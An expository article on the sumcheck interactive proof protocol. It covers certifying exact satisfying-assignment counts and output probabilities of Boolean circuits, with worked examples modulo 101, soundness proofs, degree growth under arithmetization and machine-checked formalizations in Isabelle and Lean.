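# Sumcheck protocols for certifying exact counts and output probabilities of circuits

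## What is claimed when an exact output probability is certified?

The sumcheck protocol is a procedure from computational complexity theory for checking a sum that has exponentially many terms. A prover, which may have any amount of computing power and need not be trusted, states the value of the sum. A verifier, which has far too little computing power to add up the terms, sends the prover a short series of random numbers, checks the replies, and accepts or rejects the stated value. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique. Cryptographers now use it to build short proofs that a computer ran a program correctly, which is the setting of MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026).

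One sum the protocol can check is the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Dividing that number by the total number of possible inputs gives the exact probability that the circuit outputs 1 on a random input.

### A circuit and its count

A Boolean circuit takes $n$ input bits, passes them through $S$ gates and returns one output bit. Each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of bits that come from the inputs or from earlier gates. Here is a small one, with $n = 3$ and $S = 3$:

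$C(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$

If $x_1 = 1$, both OR gates output 1 whatever the other two bits are, so the circuit outputs 1 on all four such inputs. If $x_1 = 0$, the circuit outputs 1 only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, which adds the single input 011. The count of $C$, written $N$, is therefore 5. Its output probability is $N/2^n = 5/8$, the chance that $C$ outputs 1 when a fair coin sets each input bit.

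Because $2^n$ is known, claiming an exact output probability is the same as claiming an exact integer, the number of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. For a circuit with 100 inputs, the counts $N$ and $N + 1$ give probabilities that differ by about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and at most one of them is correct. Sampling only estimates the probability. Ten thousand random inputs would give the output probability of $C$ to within about one percentage point in roughly 19 runs out of 20. But no feasible number of samples would reliably distinguish a 100-input circuit that outputs 1 on a single input from one that never does.

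The circuit $C$ is also a Boolean formula, because no gate's output feeds more than one other gate. An input that makes a formula true is called a satisfying assignment, and the problem of counting them is called #SAT (pronounced "sharp SAT"). #SAT belongs to a class of counting problems called #P, which Lund and colleagues define through the number of accepting computations of a certain kind of machine. In plainer terms, each problem in #P has a fast test for candidate solutions, and the answer is the number of candidates that pass. A test is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Counting the valid colourings of a map is in #P, and so is counting the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1.

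#SAT is complete for #P, as Vasudevan (2021), in *The Power of Interactive Proofs*, notes. This means that a fast conversion turns any problem in the class into #SAT, so a way to certify #SAT counts is a way to certify all of them.

The obvious way to compute such a count is to try every input. That takes eight evaluations for $C$, but a 100-bit circuit has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them a second would need about forty trillion years. New algorithms in October 2026 changed the theory of counting considerably but made no difference in practice. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that counts the satisfying assignments of formulas built from three-variable clauses, in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, $n$. This refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely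 used conjecture that no method this fast can even decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. OpenAI announced a similar counting algorithm at about the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it is still an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a limit far beyond what any computer's memory could hold.

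### Why nobody knows how to write down a short proof

Five different accepted inputs prove that $N$ is at least 5, and anyone can check an accepted input, such as 011, by evaluating three gates. Proving that $N = 5$ also requires showing that there is no sixth accepted input, which is harder. For $C$, one can check that the output is 0 on each of the three remaining inputs, but for a circuit with 100 input bits, checking the remaining inputs would take as long as the original search.

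Some counts of zero have short proofs. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai imagines King Arthur trying to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies, using only couples who like each other. A set of 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies proves that no such arrangement exists, and the king can check this in minutes. Arthur then asks for a seating plan at the Round Table in which no two neighbours fight. If there is none, Merlin knows of no similarly short proof.

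There is reason to think that exact counts for general circuits do not always have short certificates. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short written proof that a fast, deterministic checker can confirm, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. The question "Does this formula have no satisfying assignment?" is coNP-complete, which means that it is in coNP and every other question in coNP converts into it. A scheme of short certificates for exact counts would have to cover the case $N = 0$, which would put this question in NP. All of coNP would then be in NP, and exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion, so NP and coNP would be the same class.

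Most complexity theorists think that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P and NP differ. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and swapping "yes" and "no" keeps a question in P, so if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP. The P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the protocol, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The obstacle to short certificates is therefore a conjecture, though a very well supported one. It also concerns only whether every circuit has a short certificate. Some counting programs do write certificates, and for a particular formula these may be short enough to use.

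### What an interactive proof guarantees

The way around the obstacle is to replace the written proof with a protocol in which the verifier may ask questions and toss coins. The verifier must then accept a small chance of error.

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover and a verifier at the end of which the verifier accepts or rejects a claim, here "circuit $C$ has count $N$". The verifier's work must be polynomial in the length of the claim. The standard definition has two conditions:

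1. Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
2. Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover whatsoever gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3.

The fractions are conventional, and repetition can make both errors arbitrarily small. In the protocol for counts, the verifier always accepts a true claim, even without repetition, so it can err only by accepting a false one. The protocol's soundness error is the largest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. This limit holds even for provers with unlimited computing power, so it does not depend on any cryptographic assumption.

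The coins are essential. If the verifier's questions were predictable, the prover could write out the entire conversation in advance, and the verifier could check it alone. That conversation would be an ordinary NP certificate and would face the same obstacle. The coins need not be secret, as long as the prover has to commit to each answer before it sees the next challenge. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier sends its random numbers to the prover as the challenges.

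The output probability 5/8 is taken over random inputs to the circuit, and the claim about it is exact. The soundness error is taken over the verifier's coin flips and does not depend on how often the circuit outputs 1. A soundness error of $10^{-18}$ means that if the claim is false, the prover has at most a $10^{-18}$ chance of getting the verifier to accept it. It does not mean that $N = 5$ holds with probability $1 - 10^{-18}$ after acceptance, because that probability also depends on how likely the prover was to make a false claim.

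### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The protocol checks claims using polynomials, with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. The only numbers are $0, 1, \dots, p - 1$, and each sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by $p$. For example, modulo 13, $9 + 7 = 3$ and $5 \times 8 = 1$. Because $p$ is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse, so division works too. A finite set of numbers with these properties is called a finite field. Working in a finite field keeps the numbers short and lets the verifier pick one uniformly at random, which is impossible with the set of all integers.

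The prime $p$ must be larger than $2^n$ so that all the possible counts, from 0 to $2^n$, stay distinct modulo $p$. Modulo 5, for example, a count of 5 equals a count of 0, so a verifier could not distinguish the circuit $C$ from one that never outputs 1.

The protocol's soundness depends on the root bound, the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most $d$, agree on at most $d$ points of the field. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$, and they agree exactly at its roots. Dividing out a factor $X - a$ for each root $a$ lowers the degree by one, so there are at most $d$ roots. The argument needs a field, and the integers modulo 8 are not one because 8 is not prime. Modulo 8, the polynomial $X^2 - 1$ has degree 2 but four roots: 1, 3, 5 and 7.

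For example, the polynomials $(1 + X)^2$ and $1 + 3X$ agree at $X = 0$, where both are 1, and at $X = 1$, where both are 4. Their difference is $X(X - 1)$, so they agree nowhere else. Modulo 13, they differ at the other eleven points. At $X = 5$, the first is 36, which is 10 modulo 13, and the second is 16, which is 3 modulo 13.

Comparing the two polynomials at a single random point therefore misses the difference with probability 2/13. With the prime $2^{61} - 1$, which is large enough for circuits with up to 60 inputs, the chance falls below one in $10^{18}$. In general it is at most $d/p$, where $d$ is the degree and $p$ is the prime. So one random evaluation is nearly as good as comparing the polynomials everywhere when $d$ is small and $p$ is large.

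### Where the protocol came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. Babai independently proposed a version that used public coins. For some years interactive proofs looked like a modest extension of NP, and Babai recalls finding it plausible that they could not handle coNP at all. Fortnow and Sipser had even constructed an oracle, a hypothetical black box that every machine can query in a single step, relative to which coNP does not have interactive proofs. This meant that an argument that holds relative to every oracle could not prove that coNP has interactive proofs, and many arguments in the field were of that kind.

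Noam Nisan tried anyway, with the permanent, a function that looked hopelessly hard. The permanent of a square matrix is given by the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus; for a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ it is $ad + bc$. Computing it for matrices of 0s and 1s is complete for #P. On 27 November 1989, by Babai's account, Nisan e-mailed a few friends that the permanent has interactive proofs with several provers, whom the verifier questions separately. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover was enough. A single-prover protocol followed in Chicago on 11 December, and Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced it by e-mail two days later. The oracle result does not rule out their protocol, because the protocol uses algebraic properties of the permanent that a black box does not provide.

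The choice of the permanent still looks sound. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, proved Valiant's conjecture that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. A verifier therefore cannot replace the prover with a small circuit of this kind, though the theorem does not rule out a fast program that works on the bits in some other way.

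Counting satisfying assignments by first converting the problem to a permanent is awkward. In Babai's example, Merlin converts the seating plan for 150 knights into the permanent of a matrix with 103,680,300 rows. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, removed this step by turning the formula itself into a polynomial and summing that polynomial over all inputs. Vasudevan and the MIT notes teach the protocol in this form.

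On 26 December 1989, less than two weeks after the Chicago announcement, Shamir announced a stronger result in an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". IP is the class of all questions that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Exact counting is in PSPACE, since a machine can step through the inputs one at a time and keep only a running total. Shamir added a way to handle formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate, where a direct translation lets the degree of the polynomial double at each "for all". Earlier work had shown that every question in IP is also in PSPACE, so the two classes are equal.

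## How does the sumcheck protocol verify a sum of 2^n terms?

The verifier checks the sum without adding up its $2^n$ terms. The two parties first replace the formula with a polynomial $g$ that has the same values on all 0/1 inputs. Then, in each of $n$ rounds, the verifier fixes one variable of $g$ to a random number, which halves the number of terms in the sum. After the last round, only one value of $g$ is left, which the verifier can compute without help.

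### From a formula to a polynomial

The translation is simplest for a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Such a formula is an AND of clauses, each clause is an OR of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is one with three variables and two clauses:

$\varphi = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$

If $x_1 = 0$, the first clause requires $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3$ is free, which gives two satisfying assignments. If $x_1 = 1$, the second clause requires $x_3 = 1$ and $x_2$ is free, which gives two more. The count is therefore 4 out of 8.

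Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, translate such formulas one clause at a time. The literal $x_i$ becomes the polynomial $x_i$, and its negation becomes $1 - x_i$. A clause is false only when all its literals are false, so its polynomial is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − literal). For the two clauses of $\varphi$ this gives

$1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$

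$1 - x_1(1 - x_3) = 1 - x_1 + x_1x_3$

An AND of clauses becomes a product, so the polynomial for the whole formula is

$g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1 - x_1 + x_1x_3)$

On a 0/1 input, each factor is 1 if its clause is true and 0 if it is false. So $g$ is 1 on the four satisfying assignments and 0 on the other four inputs, and its sum over all eight is the count. Replacing the formula with a polynomial in this way is called arithmetization.

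Unlike the formula, $g$ is also defined at points outside $\{0,1\}^3$. For example, $g(5, 7, 11) = (-23)(51) = -1173$. The protocol relies on values like this, even though this number is neither a truth value nor a count.

Each factor has degree at most 1 in each variable, so the degree of $g$ in $x_i$ is at most $d_i$, the number of clauses that contain $x_i$. Here $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = d_3 = 1$. If a formula has $m$ clauses with at most three literals each, the $d_i$ add up to at most $3m$. The verifier can evaluate $g$ at a point without multiplying out the product, which could produce exponentially many terms. It computes each factor separately and multiplies the results, which takes a few operations per clause.

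The polynomial depends on how the formula is written. Goenka and Jhanwar point out that $\varphi \text{ AND } \varphi$ has the same satisfying assignments as $\varphi$, but if the polynomial for $\varphi$ is $g$, the polynomial for $\varphi \text{ AND } \varphi$ is $g^2$. The two polynomials agree on 0/1 inputs, where squaring changes nothing, but can differ elsewhere. A prover that simplified $\varphi \text{ AND } \varphi$ to $\varphi$ before starting could therefore send messages that the verifier rejects, even if its claimed count is correct.

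### Replacing two claims with one

The sum over all inputs is the sum over those with $x_1 = 0$ plus the sum over those with $x_1 = 1$. In the example, each half contributes 2, so the true count is 4. Suppose a prover claims a count of 5 and, when the verifier asks for the two halves, answers 2 and 3. These add up to the false count of 5, so one of them must be wrong, but the verifier does not know which.

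Checking both halves, then both halves of each half, would take as long as computing the full sum. Flipping a coin at each step and checking only one half takes little work, but it rarely catches a cheating prover. The prover can put the whole error in one half each time, so the verifier finds it only if all $n$ coin flips pick the half with the error. This happens with probability $2^{-n}$, or 1/8 for three variables.

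In sumcheck, the verifier asks the prover for a low-degree polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two halves of the sum, then continues from its value at a random point of the field. If the polynomial is wrong at 0 or 1, the root bound implies that it is also wrong at almost every other point, so the prover can no longer confine the error to one half.

Lund and colleagues first used this step on permanents. Given claimed permanents for two matrices $C$ and $D$, their verifier asks for the permanent of $C + x(D - C)$ as a polynomial in $x$. It compares the polynomial's values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ with the two claims, then picks a random number $a$ and goes on to check the permanent of the single matrix $C + a(D - C)$.

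### The protocol

Both parties know the formula, and therefore $g$ and the degrees $d_1, \dots, d_n$. They also know the prime $p$, and all arithmetic is modulo $p$.

1. The prover sends the claimed count $K$. The verifier rejects it unless it is a whole number from 0 to $2^n$, and otherwise sets $v_0 = K$.
2. In round $i$, the prover sends a polynomial $g_i(T)$ in one variable, as a list of coefficients. The honest prover sends the round polynomial, which is the sum of $g(r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, T, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$ over all 0/1 values of $x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n$.
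3. The verifier rejects if $g_i$ has degree above $d_i$ or if $g_i(0) + g_i(1) \neq v_{i-1}$.
4. Otherwise the verifier draws the challenge $r_i$ uniformly from $0, 1, \dots, p - 1$, sends it to the prover and sets $v_i = g_i(r_i)$.
5. After round $n$, the verifier computes $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ from the formula and accepts if the result equals $v_n$.

If the claim is true and the prover is honest, every check succeeds. Adding the round polynomial's values at 0 and 1 sums over both values of $x_i$, which gives the previous round polynomial's value at $r_{i-1}$. In the last round, no variables remain to sum over, so $g_n(r_n)$ equals $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$.

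These checks compare $K$ with the count only modulo $p$, so $p$ must exceed $2^n$ to keep the possible counts distinct modulo $p$. A claim of 105 would still be indistinguishable from a claim of 4 modulo 101, so step 1 also checks that $K$ is in range.

### An honest run modulo 101

The prime 101 is larger than $2^3 = 8$, so it is big enough for $\varphi$. The honest prover claims $K = 4$.

*Round 1.* Summing $g(T, x_2, x_3)$ over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is easy here, because $x_2$ occurs only in the first factor and $x_3$ only in the second. The first factor adds up to $1 + T$ and the second to $2 - T$, so the prover sends

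$g_1(T) = (1 + T)(2 - T) = 2 + T - T^2$

The verifier finds $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 2 + 2 = 4$, which matches the claim. It draws the challenge $r_1 = 5$ and computes $g_1(5) = -18$, which is 83 modulo 101.

*Round 2.* With $x_1 = 5$, the first factor is $5 - 4T$ and the second is $-4 + 5x_3$. Summing over $x_3$ gives $(5 - 4T)(-3)$, so the prover sends

$g_2(T) = 12T - 15$

The values $g_2(0) = -15$ and $g_2(1) = -3$ add up to $-18$, as required. The verifier draws $r_2 = 7$ and computes $g_2(7) = 69$.

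*Round 3.* With $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 7$, the first factor is $-23$, and the prover sends

$g_3(T) = -23(-4 + 5T) = 92 - 115T$

The values of $g_3$ at 0 and 1 are 92 and $-23$, which add up to 69. The verifier draws $r_3 = 11$ and computes $g_3(11) = -1173$, which is 39 modulo 101.

For the final check, the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial directly. It gets $g(5, 7, 11) = (-23)(51) = -1173$, which is again 39 modulo 101, and accepts.

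### The same run with a false count

Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 5. The true first message would fail the verifier's check, because its values at 0 and 1 add to 4. The prover must send a different polynomial, such as $2 + 2T - T^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. This polynomial differs from the true one by $T$, so the two agree only at $T = 0$.

The table shows the run if the verifier draws the same challenges as before. In each round, the prover again picks a message that passes the sum check and agrees with the true polynomial at 0.

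| Round | Required sum | Prover sends | True polynomial | Challenge | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $2 + 2T - T^2$ | $2 + T - T^2$ | 5 | 88 | 83 |
| 2 | 88 | $17T - 15$ | $12T - 15$ | 7 | 3 | 69 |
| 3 | 3 | $92 - 80T$ | $92 - 115T$ | 11 | 20 | 39 |

All three sum checks succeed, but the prover is now committed to the value 20. The verifier computes $g(5, 7, 11) = 39$, so it rejects. The initial error was 1, and with these messages each challenge multiplies it, giving 5, then 35, then $385 \equiv 82 \equiv 20 - 39 \pmod{101}$.

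If $r_1$ had been 0, both polynomials would have given the value 2, and the prover's next claim, that $g(0, x_2, x_3)$ adds up to 2, would have been true. The prover could then have sent honest messages in the remaining rounds, and the verifier would have accepted the false count. A challenge of 0 in the second or third round would have had the same effect. This prover therefore succeeds with probability $1 - (100/101)^3$, or about 2.9%.

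A more careful prover can do slightly better by sending a polynomial of degree 2 in round 1, which allows two lucky challenges instead of one. Adding $38(T - 2)(T - 3)$ to the true polynomial also raises the sum of the values at 0 and 1 from 4 to 5 modulo 101, but leaves the values at 2 and 3 unchanged. The lecture slides *Lecture 4* give an example of this type of lie, in which the prover sends $2x$ in place of $x^2$ and escapes detection if the challenge is 0 or 2. With two lucky challenges in the first round and one in each of the others, the prover's chance of deceiving the verifier about $\varphi$ rises to about 3.9%.

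The sum checks only test whether the prover's messages are consistent with one another, and the final evaluation is the only step that compares them with the formula. MIT's notes give an example in which the verifier rejects even though the claimed sum is correct. The polynomial is $x_1 + x_2$ modulo 7, and its true sum is 4. The prover is honest in round 1 but then sends $4x_2$ instead of $5 + x_2$. Both sum checks succeed, but in the final evaluation the prover's polynomial gives 5 and the verifier computes 1 from the original polynomial. A rejection therefore shows that the prover departed from the protocol, but not necessarily that the claimed count was wrong.

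### Why a false claim rarely survives

For any polynomial $g$ in the variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with degree at most $d_i$ in $x_i$, the soundness error is at most

$\dfrac{d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_n}{p}$

The proof is by induction on $n$. If $n = 0$, $g$ is a constant. The verifier compares the claim with this constant directly, so it always rejects a false claim.

We assume that the bound holds for $n - 1$ variables and consider a prover who makes a false claim $K$ about a sum over $n$ variables. Let $g_1$ be the true round polynomial and $h$ the polynomial the prover sends. The values of $g_1$ at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, which is not $K$, so the verifier rejects immediately if $h = g_1$. The prover must therefore send a different polynomial of degree at most $d_1$. By the root bound, $h$ and $g_1$ agree on at most $d_1$ points, so the random challenge $r_1$ is one of these points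 with probability at most $d_1/p$. We count every such case as a win for the prover.

In all other cases $h(r_1) \neq g_1(r_1)$. The prover is then left with a false claim about the sum of $g(r_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$, which has $n - 1$ variables and degrees at most $d_2, \dots, d_n$. By assumption, the verifier accepts this claim with probability at most $(d_2 + \cdots + d_n)/p$. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

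For $\varphi$ modulo 101 the bound is 4/101, just under 4%, so the careful prover above nearly achieves it. The bound holds even when each message depends on all earlier challenges. It also holds for randomized provers, since a randomized strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones and cannot beat the best of them.

The degree check in step 3 is essential. Without it, the prover could add $1 - T^{100}$ to the true first message. By Fermat's little theorem, $T^{100}$ is 1 modulo 101 for every $T$ except 0, so the extra term equals 1 at $T = 0$ and 0 everywhere else. The values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 5, and the prover's polynomial would still agree with the true one at 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

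The soundness error is negligible with a prime of practical size, such as $2^{61} - 1$. For a formula with 40 variables, each in at most two clauses, the degrees add up to at most 80, so the error is at most $80/(2^{61} - 1)$, or about 3.5 in $10^{17}$. For a more typical formula with 160 three-literal clauses, the degrees add up to at most 480, so the error is at most about 2 in $10^{16}$.

With many variables, a prime large enough to hold the count gives a tiny error, since the bound is then below $3m/2^n$. With few variables, the verifier has to choose a larger prime than the count requires. Goenka and Jhanwar state that the prime must be larger than both $2^n$ and $3m/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the soundness error the verifier can tolerate.

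### What the verifier has to do

A polynomial of degree $d_i$ has $d_i + 1$ coefficients, so the prover sends $n + d_1 + \cdots + d_n$ numbers modulo $p$ in total. The verifier sends one challenge per round. For a formula with $m$ clauses of at most three literals, the prover sends at most $n + 3m$ numbers and the verifier sends $n$.

In the 40-variable example with degree 2, the prover sends 120 numbers of 61 bits each, or 915 bytes, and the verifier's challenges add 305 bytes. For the 160-clause formula, the prover sends about 4 kilobytes. These messages certify sums of $2^{40}$ terms, about 1.1 trillion.

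The computing time is similarly small. In each round the verifier evaluates a short polynomial at three points (0, 1 and the challenge), and at the end it evaluates $g$ once. Goenka and Jhanwar put the total at $O(n + m)$ additions and multiplications modulo $p$, so it grows in proportion to the number of variables plus the number of clauses. The 160-clause formula needs a few thousand such operations, which an ordinary computer does in well under a millisecond.

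The numbers get longer as $n$ grows, because $p$ must exceed $2^n$. If the number of clauses is proportional to $n$ and the prime has about $n$ bits, the prover and verifier exchange $O(n^2)$ bits. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-literal clauses, they could use the prime $2^{127} - 1$, and the prover would then send at most about 21 kilobytes. Only the verifier saves work, because the honest prover's messages are sums over exponentially many inputs.

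The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Lund and colleagues note that general methods can cut it by any constant factor. But if a protocol for the permanent used the same number of rounds for every matrix size, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse. Most theorists expect all the levels of this hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, to be different. As far as Lund and colleagues knew, their protocol was the first interactive proof that seemed to need more than a fixed number of rounds.

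### Why the challenges must come after the messages

The soundness proof assumes that the prover commits to each polynomial before it learns the challenge. A prover that knows the challenge in advance can cheat without any risk. Suppose it knows that $r_1$ will be 5 and wants to claim a count of 5 for $\varphi$. It sends

$25 + 57T - T^2$

The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 81, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101. At $T = 5$ the value is 285, or 83 modulo 101, which is also the value of the true polynomial there. The false claim has turned into a true one, so the prover can copy the rest of the honest run.

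Knowing just one later challenge helps the prover nearly as much, because it can carry the error forward to that round and cancel it there. In a round of degree 1, this fails only when the challenge is 51 modulo 101.

The verifier therefore needs a good source of randomness. Lund and colleagues describe how to draw a number modulo $p$ with fair coin flips. For $p = 101$, seven flips give a number from 0 to 127, and the verifier tries again whenever it gets 101 or more. This could take many attempts, so their verifier accepts after enough failures, which raises the soundness error very slightly.

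The order of events also explains why a recording of the conversation proves nothing to an outsider. Suppose a file contains the claim 5, the polynomials $25 + 57T - T^2$, $12T - 15$ and $92 - 115T$, and the challenges 5, 7 and 11. Every check succeeds, including the final evaluation to 39, but the count is 4. Anyone can write such a file alone by choosing the challenges first and fitting the polynomials to them, and it will pass the same tests as a genuine recording. A recording therefore convinces only the verifier who drew the challenges, or someone who trusts that verifier to have drawn them honestly and in the right order.

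Lund and colleagues contrast interactive proofs with "publishable proofs", in which the prover writes a single message that anyone can check years later with fresh coin flips. A sumcheck conversation is not publishable in this sense because the prover's second polynomial depends on the first challenge, so a reader who flips new coins would need the prover to answer again. Writing down the answers to all possible challenges is impractical, since the second round alone would need up to $p$ polynomials, which is more than $10^{18}$ for $p = 2^{61} - 1$. Practical systems remove the interaction by computing the challenges with a hash function, which requires an additional assumption.

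### Machine-checked proofs of soundness

The soundness proof is short, but published proof systems with longer analyses have contained serious mistakes. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger list several in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024). In one case, the public setup data contained extra information that made the system insecure, which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. Because many such systems are built on sumcheck, the paper also proves the sumcheck theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every logical step.

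The proof checked in Isabelle shows that the verifier always accepts an honest prover with a true claim, and that the soundness error is at most $nD/p$ for numbers modulo $p$. Here $D$ is the polynomial's total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. This bound is weaker than the one proved above. For $\varphi$ the total degree is 4, so the checked bound is 12/101 instead of 4/101. In the 40-variable example the total degree is at most 80, which gives about 1.4 in $10^{15}$ instead of 3.5 in $10^{17}$, a difference that hardly matters at that size. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues remark that the largest degree in any single variable could replace $D$.

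The formalization also revealed a gap in the usual textbook argument. Many written proofs use induction on the number of variables that occur in the polynomial and rely on the assumption that each round removes exactly one, but a challenge can remove more. In the example, setting $x_1 = 0$ gives $g(0, x_2, x_3) = x_2$, which removes $x_3$ as well as $x_1$. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues fixed this by using induction on a fixed list of variables, whether or not each one still occurs in the polynomial.

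The sumcheck theorem is about the sum of a given polynomial. The clause-by-clause translation of a formula into a polynomial separately ensures that this sum equals the formula's number of satisfying assignments. A mistake in the translation would let the protocol certify the wrong count, even though its guarantee about the polynomial's sum would still hold.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) builds on the Isabelle proof. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, checks a layered circuit by running one sumcheck per layer. Kim applies it to circuits that check updates to a kind of authenticated database. The Isabelle development has 11,112 lines and no unfinished proofs. AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the proof scripts under Kim's direction, but confidence in the proofs depends on Isabelle, which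 checks each step regardless of who wrote it.

Kim distinguishes results checked in Isabelle from those proved only on paper. The bound that uses the sum of the per-variable degrees is proved only on paper, as is a step about the final evaluation. The bound checked in Isabelle limits how often an error survives all the layers. It applies to polynomials that agree with the correct one on 0/1 inputs and have a low enough total degree. To apply it, Kim uses a polynomial that agrees with the verifier's on 0/1 inputs, but generally not at the random point used in the last check. The machine-checked bound therefore does not cover the actual verifier by itself, and Kim covers the remaining step with a written proof.

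Proofs of the GKR protocol now also exist in Lean, another proof assistant. Kim reports that the community library complexitylib contains proofs of completeness and soundness for layered circuits of addition and multiplication gates over any finite field. The results for Kim's own system apply to the interactive protocol with uniformly random, independent challenges, but not to the verifier program that ships with the system.

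## How is a circuit turned into a polynomial the verifier can evaluate?

The clause-by-clause translation needs a list of clauses, but a circuit is a list of gates. The natural approach is to go through the gates in order and replace $a$ AND $b$ with $ab$, $a$ OR $b$ with $a + b - ab$, and NOT $a$ with $1 - a$. These polynomials give the right bit whenever $a$ and $b$ are bits. For the circuit $C(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$, which has a count of 5, the result is

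$g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(x_1 + x_3 - x_1x_3)$

This works well for $C$ because $g$ has degree 2 in $x_1$ and degree 1 in the other variables. The honest prover's first message is $(1 + T)^2$, which equals 1 at $T = 0$ and 4 at $T = 1$. But in a deeper circuit, the degree can become so large that no prover could send the round polynomials.

### How the degree grows

Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees. This matters little in a formula, where each gate's output feeds only one other gate, because the degree in $x_i$ is at most the number of times $x_i$ appears. A circuit can use the same output several times, so the degree can double at each level and become exponential in the circuit's height (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023, *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*).

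Here is a circuit in which this happens. The first level has two gates, $a_1 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ and $b_1 = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$. Every later level combines the two previous outputs in the same way:

$a_{k+1} = a_k \text{ AND } b_k \qquad b_{k+1} = a_k \text{ OR } b_k$

At level 1, both polynomials have degree 1 in each variable. The degree doubles at each later level, so at level $k$ it is $2^{k-1}$. A circuit with 40 levels has only 80 gates, but the degree is $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion. After the verifier replaces $x_1$ with a random number, the honest prover's next message is a polynomial of this degree in $x_2$, which takes about 4 terabytes with 61-bit numbers.

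The first level sorts two bits, and the other 39 only sort them again, so $a_{40}$ is still $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ on 0/1 inputs. The polynomial $x_1x_2$ would work equally well, but the gate-by-gate translation does not produce it.

The only problem is that the messages are too long. The verifier's final check evaluates the huge polynomial at one point, which takes 80 small steps, one per gate.

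### Low degree alone is not enough

Every function on 0/1 inputs has a polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that agrees with it on those inputs. There is only one such polynomial, because a polynomial of degree 1 in a variable is fixed by its values at 0 and 1. It is called the function's multilinear extension. For $C$ it is

$\tilde{C}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$

Its sum over the eight inputs is 5, as it should be, and the first round polynomial is $1 + 3T$. With the multilinear extension, every message in the sumcheck protocol would have two coefficients. But the final check is difficult, because the verifier has to evaluate the extension at a random point and has only the list of gates.

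Evaluating a circuit's multilinear extension at an arbitrary point is probably hard in general, because a verifier that could do it could compute $N$ without a prover. If a polynomial has degree 1 in a variable, its value at 1/2 is the average of its values at 0 and 1. Applying this to each variable in turn shows that the value at $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$ is the average over all $2^n$ inputs, which is the output probability $N/2^n$. For $C$, it is $1/2 + 1/4 - 1/8 = 5/8$.

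The gate-by-gate polynomial $g$ does not have this property. At the same point it equals $(3/4)(3/4) = 9/16$, which would be the output probability if the two OR gates were independent. Both gates depend on $x_1$, so they are not independent, and the error comes from the term $x_1^2$ in $g$.

One polynomial is easy to evaluate but may have very high degree, while the other has low degree but is hard to evaluate. The verifier can get both low degree and easy evaluation by adding variables, lowering the degree in extra rounds, or checking the circuit one layer at a time.

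### One new variable for each gate

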